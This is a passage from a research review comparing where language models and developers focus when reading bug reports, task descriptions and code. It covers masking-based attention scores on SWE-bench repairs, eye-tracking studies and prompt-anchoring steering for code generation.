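In one report from the Java testing library Mockito, test code appears under both the expected and the actual behaviour. The patch depended on both passages and matched the developers' own fix. Localised attention failed on two reports from the web framework Django. In one, the model relied on a sentence about a pull request that it couldn't open, and its patch lacked a check for the TypeError that an earlier passage had identified as the cause of the bug. In the other, the model relied on reference links and left out command-line options that appeared in the logs. Localised attention worked on a report from the data library xarray, where the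 model relied on a developer's hint and wrote a correct patch.

Repairs succeeded for only 5 of the 27 reports where the model attended to version information (19 per cent, by the same calculation), but this is close to the 16 per cent for localised attention in general. If attention was localised in most of those 27 reports, relying on version numbers was no worse than relying on any other single component. Repairs succeeded more often when the patch depended on a stack trace (32 of 54) or on sentences from the description (64 of 129).

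Part of the link between spread-out attention and success probably comes from measuring attention by masking parts of the report. A correct patch often combines facts from several places in the report, such as the condition that triggers the bug and the value the function should return, and masking either fact can change the patch. If a failed patch reflects neither fact, masking them may change nothing, just as masking the year may not affect an SQL query that already omits it. Report length is a less likely explanation, because longer reports have more components that could affect the patch, but models repair fewer of the bugs they describe.

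The sorting is also somewhat subjective. The paper gives no threshold for when attention counts as localised and doesn't say whether the people who sorted the reports knew which repairs had succeeded.

### When masking changes nothing

In a fifth of the reports, qwen3-32b wrote the same patch whichever component the researchers masked. It repaired 42 per cent of these bugs, almost the same as its overall rate. The reports may repeat their key facts, so that no single component is essential. The bug may also be obvious from the function itself, which was in the prompt and never masked. Attention to code needs its own comparison. *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) makes such a comparison between developers and two earlier neural repair models, using 98 recorded bug-fixing sessions.

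A model may also have memorized the fix from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, reproduced the corrected code, including the line numbers of the change.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models SWE-bench Verified reports piece by piece, without the project's code. For more than 65 per cent of the tasks, each model recalled details it had not yet been shown. These included the names of affected files, which a model could sometimes guess from general knowledge of the project. Recall of the patch or its tests is stronger evidence of memorisation, and Chen and colleagues found it for more than 18 per cent of the tasks.

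Neither study tested qwen3-32b. Even if it had memorised some fixes, that would mainly explain the 27 successful repairs in this group. In each of the other 37 cases, it wrote the same wrong patch every time, so it may have misdiagnosed the bug from the code alone.

Memorisation could affect the other results too. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) identified tasks in both collections whose fixes were probably in the models' training data. Without those tasks, the top ten systems' repair rates on medium-difficulty bugs fell by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40 per cent for systems from 2023 to about 5 per cent for those from 2025.

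### What developers considered important

To compare models with developers, Ehsani and colleagues chose 50 Python and 50 Java bug reports. Four developers with at least five years of experience each rated the sections and picked out the key passages in 25 reports. They followed written guidelines that the researchers had refined in a pilot session.

In the agreement check on 40 reports, the first author and the original developer agreed on an average of 1.475 of their top two sections. The researchers report no such check for the phrases, so we don't know how closely two developers would agree on them.

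The researchers then compared these annotations with qwen3-32b's attention:

| Measure of attention overlap | Successful repairs | Failed repairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of section ratings | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.036 |
| Hit@1: shared top section | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.028 |
| Hit@2: shared top-two sections | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.105 |
| Phrase precision, top 20 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.027 |
| Phrase recall, top 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
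| Phrase F1, top 20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.031 |

Overlap is higher for successful repairs on every measure. The evidence is moderate because most of the p-values are not far below 0.05 and the measures are largely based on the same annotations.

The correlations are less precise than they look because many reports have only a few sections. For a report with two sections and no tied ratings, the Spearman correlation can only be 1 or −1. If every report had two sections, an average of 0.60 would mean that the developer and the model agreed on the order in 80 per cent of reports, and 0.34 would mean 67 per cent.

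Always choosing the bug description and the reproduction steps, without reading the report, would also match the developers' choices better than the model does. Developers put the bug description in their top two sections for 79 reports and the reproduction steps for 43, so this rule would share an average of 1.22 sections with them. The model averaged 1.17 in its successful repairs and about 1.05 overall. Hit@2 is therefore not evidence that the model identifies what matters in a particular report.

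Phrase overlap is low even for successful repairs, partly because a list of 20 items is too short to cover everything developers marked. Based on the precision and recall, they appear to have marked roughly 65 tokens per report. If the list also consists of tokens, its highest possible F1 is about 0.47, so 0.19 is about 40 per cent of the maximum. The model's scores are also coarse, because the researchers masked whole sentences and blocks of code.

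### A mismatch and a match

Ehsani and colleagues use a bug in pytest, a testing tool for Python, as an example of low overlap. Developers can tell pytest to skip a class of tests, but the bug made it run code from a skipped class. The annotator chose the description and the test code that showed the fault, but version information had the largest effect on qwen3-32b's patch. The patch did not stop skipped tests from running.

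The version numbers may have misled the model. Or the model may have been unable to write a good fix, and removing the numbers happened to produce a different bad patch. The attention scores would look the same in both cases.

The paper's example of high overlap is a bug report for jackson-databind, a Java library that converts objects to and from JSON. The library handled enums (fixed sets of named values) incorrectly. The developer and the model both relied mainly on the description and the stack trace, and the model's patch matched the project's own fix. The report gave unusually direct evidence of the fault, which may explain both the high overlap and the model's success.

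In another jackson-databind bug, certain fields came back as null when the library should have skipped them. The fix adds a check for null values, which claude-4-sonnet left out even though the description states the problem. The researchers write that a model which attends heavily to version numbers may miss such facts. They don't give claude-4-sonnet's scores for this report, so attention to version numbers is only a possible explanation for the omission.

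### Does misplaced attention cause failed repairs?

Ehsani and colleagues conclude that "attention misallocation is a key factor" in failed repairs. They changed the text of the report and found that parts of it influence the patch. But they didn't change a model's attention and check whether it repaired more bugs, so the link they found between attention and success is a correlation.

Difficulty could affect both. When the researchers adjusted for it, the odds ratios barely changed, from 2.07 to 2.00 for spread-out attention and from 0.40 to 0.38 for localised attention. But the difficulty labels have only three levels, and 308 of the 319 bugs are in the lower two. In Bruno and colleagues' statistical models, bugs still differed greatly in their odds of success after adjustments for difficulty, report length and the size of the fix. Even in the model with the least variation between bugs,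 a bug one standard deviation easier than average had about eleven times the average bug's odds of success.

The comparison with developers is not adjusted for the difficulty or length of the reports. A long, confusing report gives a model more irrelevant text to rely on and is harder to act on, so it could lower both overlap and success. Having only one developer per report is less of a problem for this result, because personal preferences add noise, which would normally weaken the association rather than create one. A bigger limitation is that all the overlap figures come from qwen3-32b, the weakest of the three models.

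Some of the failures may also come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the report describes a single fault in a function that finds modular roots, while the tests check fixes for three. Models often fixed the reported fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

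### What an intervention would have to show

A first test of whether attention to version numbers causes failed repairs could probably use existing patches. To calculate the section scores, Ehsani and colleagues had the models write patches for bug reports with sections removed, but they report only how similar those patches were to the originals. Running the projects' tests on them would show whether a failed repair succeeds without the version information. If attention to version numbers causes failures, removing them should fix more patches than it breaks. It should also help more than removing a section of similar length that had little influence, because any change to a prompt can produce a working patch by chance.

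That experiment would show whether version information does harm, but not whether models should attend to the same phrases as developers. To support the broader claim, researchers would have to leave the report unchanged, shift the model's attention towards the phrases that developers marked, and measure attention again to confirm the shift. They would then need to find that this shift led to more successful repairs than an equally strong shift towards other phrases.

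Existing interventions change the reports instead. Bruno and colleagues took 65 reports with a full range of information, removed one kind at a time, and gave the edited reports to an agent that explores the project and runs commands. Removing suggested fixes lowered the odds of success to 0.65 times their original level, and removing clues to the bug's location as well lowered them to 0.42 times. Removing the reproduction steps and expected behaviour had no significant effect, although developers in earlier surveys rated reproduction steps among the most useful parts of a report. An agent may therefore succeed without relying on everything developers value.

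Bruno and colleagues didn't test removing version information by itself. In their 441 reports, success was not significantly associated with details of the software environment, which include version numbers. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.60, so the data allow for a substantial effect in either direction.

Khatib and colleagues ran similar experiments with two models on another collection, SWE-bench Pro. Both models did depend on expected behaviour, as well as on clues to the bug's location. The difference from Bruno and colleagues' results may arise because they used only reports that also suggested a fix. Khatib and colleagues also found that flattening lists or removing headings could lower repair rates even though the content stayed the same. Masking a section can also disturb the layout, so some of the section's apparent influence may come from formatting.

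Rewriting bug reports can help models repair code. In *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair*, Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore each project and used what it found to write a fuller report. With GPT-5-mini, a second agent's Pass@1 rose from 41.0 to 59.7 per cent when it used these reports. But the rewritten reports contain new information. In one example, the original report says that a file reader wrongly rejects commands in lower case, but only the rewritten report mentions that the fix must also accept the value "NO" in lower case. A model could not have learned this by attending more closely to the original report.

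No one appears to have compared developer attention with the attention of an agent that explores a project. In the runs by Bruno and colleagues, agents took an average of 36.6 steps per bug, and the report was only a small part of what they read. Masking one sentence might change which file an agent opens first without changing its final patch. Agents also vary from run to run, so each masked report would need several attempts. Three attempts at every original and masked version of the 319 reports would take about 9,600 runs per model. Vals AI reports a cost of 5 cents per task for GPT-5 Mini on the Python collection, so the runs for that model would cost about $480. It solves 61 per cent of the tasks, which would leave plenty of failures to compare with the successes.

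## Eye tracking: where developers look while they read

In the Python, SQL and bug-report comparisons, people chose the important words or passages. An eye tracker instead records where they look, for how long and in what order. No one appears to have compared developers' gaze on a task description with a language model's attention to the same text. Researchers have recorded how developers read requirements, issues and documentation, but the studies that compare developers' gaze with models all use source code.

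### How eye tracking works

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes, and cameras pick up the reflections. After calibration, software works out where on the screen the person is looking. *A practical guide on conducting eye tracking studies in software engineering* (Sharafi, Sharif and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fixations, which last 100 to 300 milliseconds, from saccades, the jumps between them, which take 40 to 50 milliseconds. People take in most information during fixations. A scan path is the series of fixations in order.

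Suppose a developer reads "Return the largest even number in the list, or zero if there is none" and fixates on "largest" for 200 milliseconds, "even" for 150, "none" for 300, and then "even" again for 250. The totals are 400 milliseconds for "even", 300 for "none" and 200 for "largest". The order also shows that the developer went back from "none" to "even", perhaps to check what "none" refers to. If the developer had only marked "even" and "none", we couldn't tell that the developer had connected the two words.

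Researchers who infer thought from gaze assume that people start to interpret a word as soon as they see it, and that their eyes stay on it while they process it. But a developer can look at the word "even" in a task description while thinking about empty lists. Eye trackers also record only where the small central area of sharp vision is pointed, so a developer may read a short word such as "or" without looking directly at it.

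Accuracy is a bigger problem for single words. Common trackers are accurate to between half a degree and one degree, and they drift during a session. At a distance of 50 cm, one degree is almost a centimetre, which can place a fixation on the wrong word or line. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) therefore credits each fixation to every character within four columns and one line of the recorded point. Under that rule, a fixation on the "v" of "even" would also count towards "largest" and "number", and towards the text directly above and below.

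### Why a long look is ambiguous

A cluster of fixations can mean that a passage interests the reader or that the reader finds it difficult. Saddler, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Developer Reading Behavior on Stack Overflow during API Summarization Tasks*, asked 30 people to explain parts of Java projects using only pages from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Some of the questions were about Eclipse, a programming environment. People who didn't know Eclipse spent 42 seconds on the paragraphs of text, and people who did spent 23. The newcomers may have found the text harder, or they may have needed more of it. (At most six people had a question about Eclipse, so the difference could also be chance.)

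Sharafi and colleagues warn that researchers can't tell for certain whether people understood what they looked at. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) cites an experiment in which background colours in a code editor changed where novices looked but didn't significantly change how well they understood the code. Researchers therefore tend to interpret gaze together with interviews, surveys or task results.

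A control group could partly separate a word's difficulty from its importance to the task. One group would read the description to write the function, and the control group would only check its spelling. If the first group looked at "none" for 600 milliseconds and the control group for 450, the programming task would account for only the extra 150 milliseconds. It would be fairer to compare a model's attention with this extra time than with the total, because long or unusual words take longer to read whatever the reader's purpose.

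### What developers look at in text

Saddler and colleagues give the most detailed figures for text. Participants spent nearly 45 per cent of their looking time on paragraphs and about 40 per cent on code. They paid little attention to titles and comments. They didn't look at the title on 42 of 62 page visits, and they skipped the comments on 21 of the 49 visits to pages that had them.

Professionals spent longer on paragraphs than on code (29 seconds versus 19), while students spent longer on code (24 seconds versus 20). The researchers write that professionals visited code 18 per cent more often, but their table shows more fixations on code for students (37.9) than for professionals (32.0). If professionals spend more time on text than students do, a comparison between a model and "developers" will depend on which developers the researchers recruit. Most of these participants rated their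 own Java skills in the bottom two of five levels.

Karras, Risch and Klünder (2021), in *Linking Use Cases and Associated Requirements*, ran the same experiment twice, with 15 new readers each time. The readers studied a use case, which describes step by step how someone uses a system, and a list of its requirements. They mostly read one document and then the other, although the two were meant to explain each other. Only links to the requirements inside the individual fields of the use case made readers switch between the documents significantly more than they did with no links. A single list of links at the end had no significant effect. Layout can therefore change what developers connect, just as flattened lists and missing headings changed how well models repaired bugs.

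Other studies cover tasks further from programming:

- Goswami, Walia and colleagues (2016), in *Using Eye Tracking to Investigate Reading Patterns and Learning Styles*, studied people who inspect requirements documents for faults.
- In *Gaze behavior in a review-a-definition task*, reviewers checked definitions in requirements documents. They concentrated their gaze more on certain parts of the sentences when their review succeeded.
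- *How Developers Make Decisions When Choosing Issues and Reviewing Code* is a pilot study with 13 developers. One of their tasks was to rank open issues on GitHub by which to work on, and the results single out the title, description and labels.

None of these readers had to turn the text into a program. A developer who is choosing an issue can ignore a condition that becomes crucial when they start fixing the issue. Most of the studies also measured gaze on whole regions or documents, so they offer little to compare with a model's scores for single words.

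The closest comparison of human reading and model attention on ordinary text uses chatbot answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of answers and chose the better one. Reading times correlated more strongly with the attention patterns of several transformer models for the preferred answers than for the rejected ones. The readers weren't chosen for programming experience, and they were reading to judge answers rather than to carry out instructions.

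### Four comparisons on code

In all four comparisons, the developers and the models worked from source code. Paltenghi and Pradel (2021), in *Thinking Like a Developer?*, tracked attention with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. They blurred the body of a Java method, and 91 participants moved the mouse to reveal a few tokens at a time while deciding what to name the method. The time a token stayed visible approximates the time spent looking at it. Huber and colleagues used the same technique with 27 developers repairing 16 short Java programs, and they cite an earlier experiment in which blurring and eye tracking gave similar results. Paltenghi and colleagues object that blurring makes people explore code unnaturally.

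One study used an eye tracker with 25 developers in 92 sessions. Each developer read files of up to about 115 lines in an ordinary editor and answered questions such as what would happen if the program skipped a function call. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking records from 27 programmers who wrote one-sentence summaries of 68 Java methods. The table gives the average rank correlation between developers and models, with a range where a study tested several models.

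| Study, all on code | Developer attention | Model attention | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltenghi and Pradel | Time each token was visible | Copy attention | 0.47 to 0.49 |
| Paltenghi and Pradel | Time each token was visible | Regular attention | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Huber and colleagues | Time each token was visible | Attention weights | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Paltenghi and colleagues | Gaze time on each character | Self-attention weights | 0.04 to 0.22 |
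| Paltenghi and colleagues | Moves from line to line | Follow-up attention | 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues | Gaze time on each token | SHAP | −0.24 to −0.09 |

Some older models have copy attention, which picks words from the input to reuse in the output. The last row covers only the methods with a statistically significant correlation. For each model, these were at most 22 per cent of the 68 methods.

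### Order of looks and follow-up attention

Most of these correlations compare how much attention each piece of code received in total. Follow-up attention compares movement, meaning which lines a developer looks at next after a given line. Paltenghi and colleagues treat a model's layers as steps in time. For each token, they list how much attention it receives from every other token in one layer, then compare this list with another token's list in the next layer. Similar lists suggest that the model's attention moved from the first token to the second.

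Suppose the attention weights from three tokens to `order` are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in one layer. In the next layer, the weights from the same three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to `copy`, and 0, 0.8 and 0.1 to `square`. The similarity to the weights for `order` (the cosine of the angle between the lists) is 0.98 for `copy` and 0.20 for `square`, so the method predicts that a developer looking at `order` will look at `copy` next. The method then sums the scores over all pairs of neighbouring layers and over the tokens in each line.

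For CodeGen, this method's top three lines included on average 47 per cent of the three lines a developer was most likely to turn to. The top three from another developer's session included 42.3 per cent. These figures measure the overlap between two lists of three, about 1.4 shared lines for the model and 1.3 for the other developer, although the researchers describe them as accuracy in predicting the next line. Rank correlation was higher between developers (0.56) than between the model and developers (0.49).

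A model can also be better than one developer at predicting another without reading code as developers do. Suppose each developer follows a shared pattern plus personal noise, and each correlates at 0.75 with the pattern. Two developers would then correlate with each other at only 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75), while a model that matched the pattern exactly would correlate at 0.75 with each of them. On that assumption, follow-up attention reaches about 65 per cent of the maximum correlation. The developers in the repair study also correlated at 0.56 with one another, so the better of its two models, at 0.44, reaches about 59 per cent of the maximum.

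A model may need little understanding of a program to match much of how developers' eyes move through it. Plain self-attention weights from CodeGen's first layer, counted in both directions, agreed with a developer's eye movements as well as another developer did (42.3 per cent), though that layer has barely begun to combine information from different parts of the code.

### Why the results disagree

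Whether a model's attention matches that of developers can depend on the scoring method alone. Paltenghi and Pradel compared the same transformer with the same developers and found a correlation of 0.47 for copy attention and −0.20 for regular attention. Copy attention has an advantage in naming methods because a method's name often reuses words from its body. In one example from Pradel's slides on the study (2023), the method is called `updateState` and the word `state` appears throughout the body. Regular attention went partly to syntax.

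Li and colleagues may also have found so little overlap because they left out brackets and semicolons. When punctuation is included, any score that ranks names above it will partly match developers' attention, much as a score that ranks "the" and "of" low will in a task description. When punctuation is left out, a score has to rank the right names highly to match.

The study's method of combining scores may have lowered the correlations further. A programmer's score for a long name is the total number or duration of fixations on it, and long names take up more space on the screen. The model's score is the average over the pieces it splits the name into. If all the influence of `getConnectionTimeout` comes from "Timeout", averaging it with two other pieces cuts the score to a third, while the programmer's score stays the same. Adding up the pieces' scores, as in the SQL comparison, would avoid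 this. The averaging could explain part of the strong agreement among the six models, whose SHAP scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.76.

Li and colleagues observe that the significant correlations are often near 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely in between, and take this as a sign that the relationship varies from method to method. But removing the non-significant results would produce that gap anyway, because with 16 tokens, for instance, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant. The average correlation over all 68 methods would be more informative.

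Correlation with developers' attention also varied by model in the eye-tracking study with questions about code. It was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, but only 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text. For all three models, it was higher on C# than on Python versions of the same programs.

Findings conflict even for particular kinds of token. Paltenghi and Pradel found that strings matter to people but models mostly give them little weight. Li and colleagues found that models rely more than people do on literals, which include strings. The first study used a naming task and attention weights from two small models, while the second used a sentence-writing task and SHAP on mostly much larger models. It is unclear which of these differences caused the conflict.

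### Does more overlap mean better answers?

Paltenghi and Pradel found that models' attention overlapped more with developers' when the models named methods well. When they counted only methods that the model had named reasonably accurately, copy attention's correlation with developers rose from 0.47 to 0.55 for the transformer and from 0.49 to 0.55 for the other model. The correlation for regular attention rose by about 0.2 in both. But a model that correctly reuses "state" in the name has to put copy attention on that word, and people looking for a name will probably look at it too. Part of the overlap therefore comes from the correct answer itself, as it does with SQL queries.

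In program repair, the models' attention overlapped with the developers', but fewer than 3 per cent of the models' patches were correct. The developers fixed the bug in 67.3 per cent of their attempts. One model put 67.1 per cent of its attention on the faulty line, the other 12.7 per cent, and the developers 36.8 per cent. Both the developers and the models were told in advance which line was faulty, which may explain some of the overlap.

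There is little sign that a model's overlap with developers is linked to how well it answers questions about code. GPT-J answered 36.3 per cent of the questions at least partly correctly and CodeGen 39.3 per cent, although their overlap with developers was very different. InCoder's overlap was higher when both it and the developer were right than when both were wrong, but the difference was not significant for the other two models.

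Li and colleagues found no significant relation between overlap and the quality of summaries, but their test could have missed a moderate benefit. They used only the significant correlations, which left about 48 of the 408 combinations of model and method, judging by their p-values. For accuracy, the estimated correlation with overlap was −0.13, but with a sample of that size the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.16. For completeness, the range is about −0.16 to 0.40.

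### Predicting gaze and comparing difficulty

Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a small language model to predict what share of a programmer's looking time each word in a piece of code receives. They used recordings from three experiments, two with Java and one with C, and tested the model each time on a participant left out of the training data. The correlation between its predictions and real gaze was 16, 64 and 467 per cent higher than an earlier system's. These are relative gains, which can look large when the starting point is low. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.28 would be a gain of 460 per cent.

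The model's self-attention weights match gaze because they were trained to, so the result doesn't show that other language models attend to code as programmers do. The input also includes the words the programmer fixated on, which makes the task closer to predicting how long people look than where they look.

Su and McMillan also predicted the order in which programmers looked at words. They scored each prediction by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For example, "largest, even, none" is one insertion away from "largest, even, none, even". Their model did better than GPT-5 and Claude on this test. But predicting a programmer's eye movements is a different task from writing code, so a general model's failure at it is only weak evidence about which words the model relies on when it writes code itself.

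Models and people can also be compared by where they make mistakes instead of where they look. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) uses an experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Some versions of the code had meaningless names, misleading names or a scrambled order of execution. The researchers gave the same tasks to seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers for the students and the two best models.

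| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Scrambled order | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Scrambled order and changed names | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Models trained to reason step by step tended to do worse on the tasks that students found hard, while the other models' results showed almost no correlation with the students'. This difference may be partly due to ability, since the five models not in the table answered only 3 to 23 per cent of the tasks correctly. When a model fails nearly every task, it is difficult to tell which tasks are harder for it.

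Misleading names lowered the two best models' scores by 11 to 12 points and the students' by only 2.5, while meaningless names hardly affected either group. These models evidently relied on what a name suggests even when the code contradicted it. This is better evidence about attention than a correlation in difficulty. A correlation would not have shown that reliance, because people and models can fail on the same task for different reasons.

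### From code to task descriptions

The measurement problems probably carry over to task descriptions. Results will still depend on whether researchers add up or average the attention given to the pieces of a word, whether they count small words, and whether they compare total attention or movements between words. People jump backwards more when they read code than ordinary text, and experienced programmers read code less linearly than novices. These patterns are less likely to carry over, because a one-sentence description leaves little room for such differences.

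Developers also read a task description for a different purpose than code they only have to summarise. An implementation has to handle special cases such as "or zero if there is none", which a summary can leave out. Developers might therefore spread their gaze over more of the description than of the code.

Li and colleagues found that models relied more than programmers did on code comments, the part of a program most like a task description. This suggests that models make heavy use of plain-language explanations when they have them, but not that they pick out the same words as a developer would.

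Existing recordings might be enough for a first comparison on text. Paltenghi and colleagues included the question as a comment in each file and recorded developers' gaze over the whole file. They published the data but report only overall agreement, so someone could still compare the developers' gaze on the questions with the models' attention to them. However, there are only 15 different questions, and each fixation is spread over neighbouring words and lines, which would blur the results. Huber and colleagues also showed developers a description of what each program should do, but they tracked attention only to the code.

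For a proper test, developers could read some of the Python task descriptions that Kou and colleagues have already labelled, and then write the functions. This would give researchers labelled words, gaze and model attention for the same sentences. They would need several readers for each description, because at one fixation per word, a 14-word description takes only about 1.4 to 4.2 seconds to read, and a single extra look can double the total time spent on a word.

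## Making models rely on the words that programmers rely on

If models make mistakes because they overlook words that programmers consider essential, making the models rely more on those words should prevent some mistakes. Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, tested this on six open code models, using the words that programmers had marked in the short Python tasks. Strengthening the influence of the marked words helped the models, but strengthening that of the whole description helped them more.

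### Fading attention to the prompt

Tian and Zhang developed their method after observing that models attend less to the prompt as they write more code. They measured this in five models as the share of the last layer's self-attention weight that fell on the prompt rather than on the code written so far. A gradient method gave a similar result.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. The weights always add up to 1, so every new token reduces the share left for the others. If every token had equal weight, a 100-token prompt's share would be 80 per cent after 25 tokens of code and 25 per cent after 300. Tian and Zhang don't compare their curves with this baseline. The prompt probably loses more than that, since Dangal and Shakya found that weights drop steeply with distance. But a falling share isn't necessarily a fault, because late in a function, the name of a variable from three lines earlier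 may be more useful to the model than the description.

The evidence that fading attention causes errors is also indirect. On LiveCodeBench, failed programs were longer on average than programs that passed, by about 40 per cent for easy and medium tasks and 96 per cent for hard ones. Tian and Zhang infer that attention fades more as programs get longer, and that this causes errors. However, tasks at the same difficulty level can need programs of different lengths, and a longer program offers more chances for mistakes even if attention never fades.

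### How the steering works

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. At temperature 0, it picks the token with the highest logit. Tian and Zhang run the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once with the chosen words masked. They replace each masked token with a neutral one so that the rest of the text keeps its position. The difference between the two sets of logits is the influence of the chosen words on the next token, and the method enlarges this difference.

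Let $F(w)$ be the logits when the influence of the chosen words is multiplied by $w$. Then $F(1)$ comes from the normal prompt and $F(0)$ from the masked one. Other values of $w$ have no prompt that would produce them, so Tian and Zhang approximate them with a Taylor series:

$$F(w) = F(0) + w\,F'(0) + \frac{w^2}{2}F''(0) + \dots$$

They keep only the first two terms and estimate the slope $F'(0)$ from the two runs, as $F(1) - F(0)$. This gives

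$$F(w) \approx F(0) + w\,[F(1) - F(0)] = w\,F(1) + (1-w)\,F(0).$$

The formula is a straight line through two measured points, and setting $w$ above 1 extends the line beyond the normal prompt. The slope estimate would be reliable if the step from 0 to 1 were small, but that step covers the whole effect of the words. Tian and Zhang argue that adding further terms would lead to the same kind of formula. However, their second-order term requires the value of $F(-1)$, which they take from the straight line, so the term is automatically zero. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

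Suppose a model is given the task "Return the largest even number in the list, or zero if there is none" and has written `return max(x for x in numbers`. The next token could be `if`, which starts a filter for even numbers, or a closing bracket, which leaves the filter out. The logit for `if` is 2.0 with the full prompt and 1.0 with "even" masked, so steering with $w = 1.25$ raises it to 1.25 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 1.0 = 2.25. The bracket's logit is 2.1 in both runs, so steering doesn't change it. The model therefore writes the filter when steered, instead of closing the bracket and producing a function that returns the largest number of any kind.

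In one of the researchers' examples, CodeLlama-7B overlooked the condition "uppercase" in a task about counting uppercase vowels. With steering, it began the function by listing the uppercase vowels and then used the list correctly.

The difference $F(1) - F(0)$ is a perturbation score, computed for every token of code. Steering multiplies this difference, so it can only change the strength of an influence that already exists. If masking "even" leaves the logits unchanged, no value of $w$ will make the model write the filter. Steering also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In the Bell number task, CodeGen already relied on "bell", and amplifying the word might only have made the same mistake more likely.

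### Gains with and without a failed test

The largest gain in Pass@1 was 12.9 points, for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on HumanEval. With steering, this model solved more of the tasks than the unsteered 33-billion-parameter version. Across all six models, the gains on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions averaged 5.5 points.

In these results, Tian and Zhang switched steering on only after a model's normal program had failed the benchmark's tests. The model thus got a second attempt at exactly the tasks it had failed, and steering could not spoil a program that already worked. They also report results with steering on for every task, as it would have to be if no tests were available:

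| Pass@1 on HumanEval | No steering | Steering after a failed test | Steering on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 15.3% | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66.4% | 70.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 33.6% | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 67.7% | 75.6% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 81.7% | 86.2% | 84.7% |
| Average gain | | 7.4 points | 4.7 points |

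The gap between the two averages suggests how often steering does harm. If the steered programs were the same in both set-ups, steering fixed the program on 7.4 per cent of the tasks and broke it on 2.7 per cent, losing about one success for every three gained.

The 4.7 points are the fairer measure of how steering affects a model's single attempt. We can't judge the 7.4 points without knowing how much a second unsteered attempt adds, which Tian and Zhang don't report. They do report how often at least one of ten unsteered programs passes. For four of the five models with this figure, ten unsteered programs solved more tasks than one unsteered and one steered program together. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, for which ten unsteered programs solved 84.0 per cent of tasks and the pair solved 88.5 per cent, so the steered attempt found solutions that nine more unsteered attempts did not.

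The strength $w$ also has to suit the model. On HumanEval, the best value was 1.05 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 1.60 for CodeLlama. Tian and Zhang tuned $w$ on a fifth of the tasks and tested it on the rest. With steering on for every task, a strength tuned this way raised Pass@1 by an average of 4.36 points on the two versions of HumanEval, while a strength tuned on a different model lowered it by 0.29. A strength tuned on MBPP still added 2.01 points. Anyone who uses the method on a new model therefore needs some tasks with tests to tune $w$ on.

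Tian and Zhang also compared their method with PASTA, which steers a model by changing the self-attention weights in selected heads. On three older models that PASTA supports, PASTA added 1.2 points on HumanEval and their method added 7.3. Raising the weights directly therefore helped much less than enlarging the difference in the output. This fits the evidence that self-attention weights are a poor guide to a word's influence, although a poor choice of heads may also explain PASTA's small gain.

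### Longer prompts gain more

To test whether steering works by countering faded attention, Tian and Zhang divided HumanEval into thirds by prompt length and steered every task:

| Prompts | Pass@1 without steering | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 74.3% | 1.1 points |
| Medium | 49.2% | 3.2 points |
| Long | 30.8% | 11.7 points |

Short prompts leave less room for improvement because the models already solve most of those tasks. But the gain as a share of the tasks the models had failed is also larger for long prompts, at 17 per cent compared with 4 per cent for short ones.

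The gains reported for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B are inconsistent with its overall result. The thirds are equal in size, so a model's gains across them should average to its gain on the whole collection. This model's three gains average 12.9 points, but its overall gain with steering on every task was 3.1. Excluding this model, the average gains across the thirds are 1.6, 1.0 and 8.8 points, so long prompts still benefit most.

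The gain may be larger for long prompts because they contain more requirements to overlook, rather than because of fading. Tian and Zhang measured fading by the prompt's share of the total weight, which falls more slowly when the prompt is long. If all tokens have equal weight, then after 100 tokens of code a 50-token prompt has a third of the weight and a 200-token prompt has two thirds.

Results on other kinds of tasks fit the fading explanation better. With steering, Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.8 points on HumanEval, 3.1 on truthfulness in answering trick questions, 1.1 on school mathematics and nothing on a multiple-choice test. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model that only has to name an option writes too little for its attention to fade.

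### Marked words against the whole description

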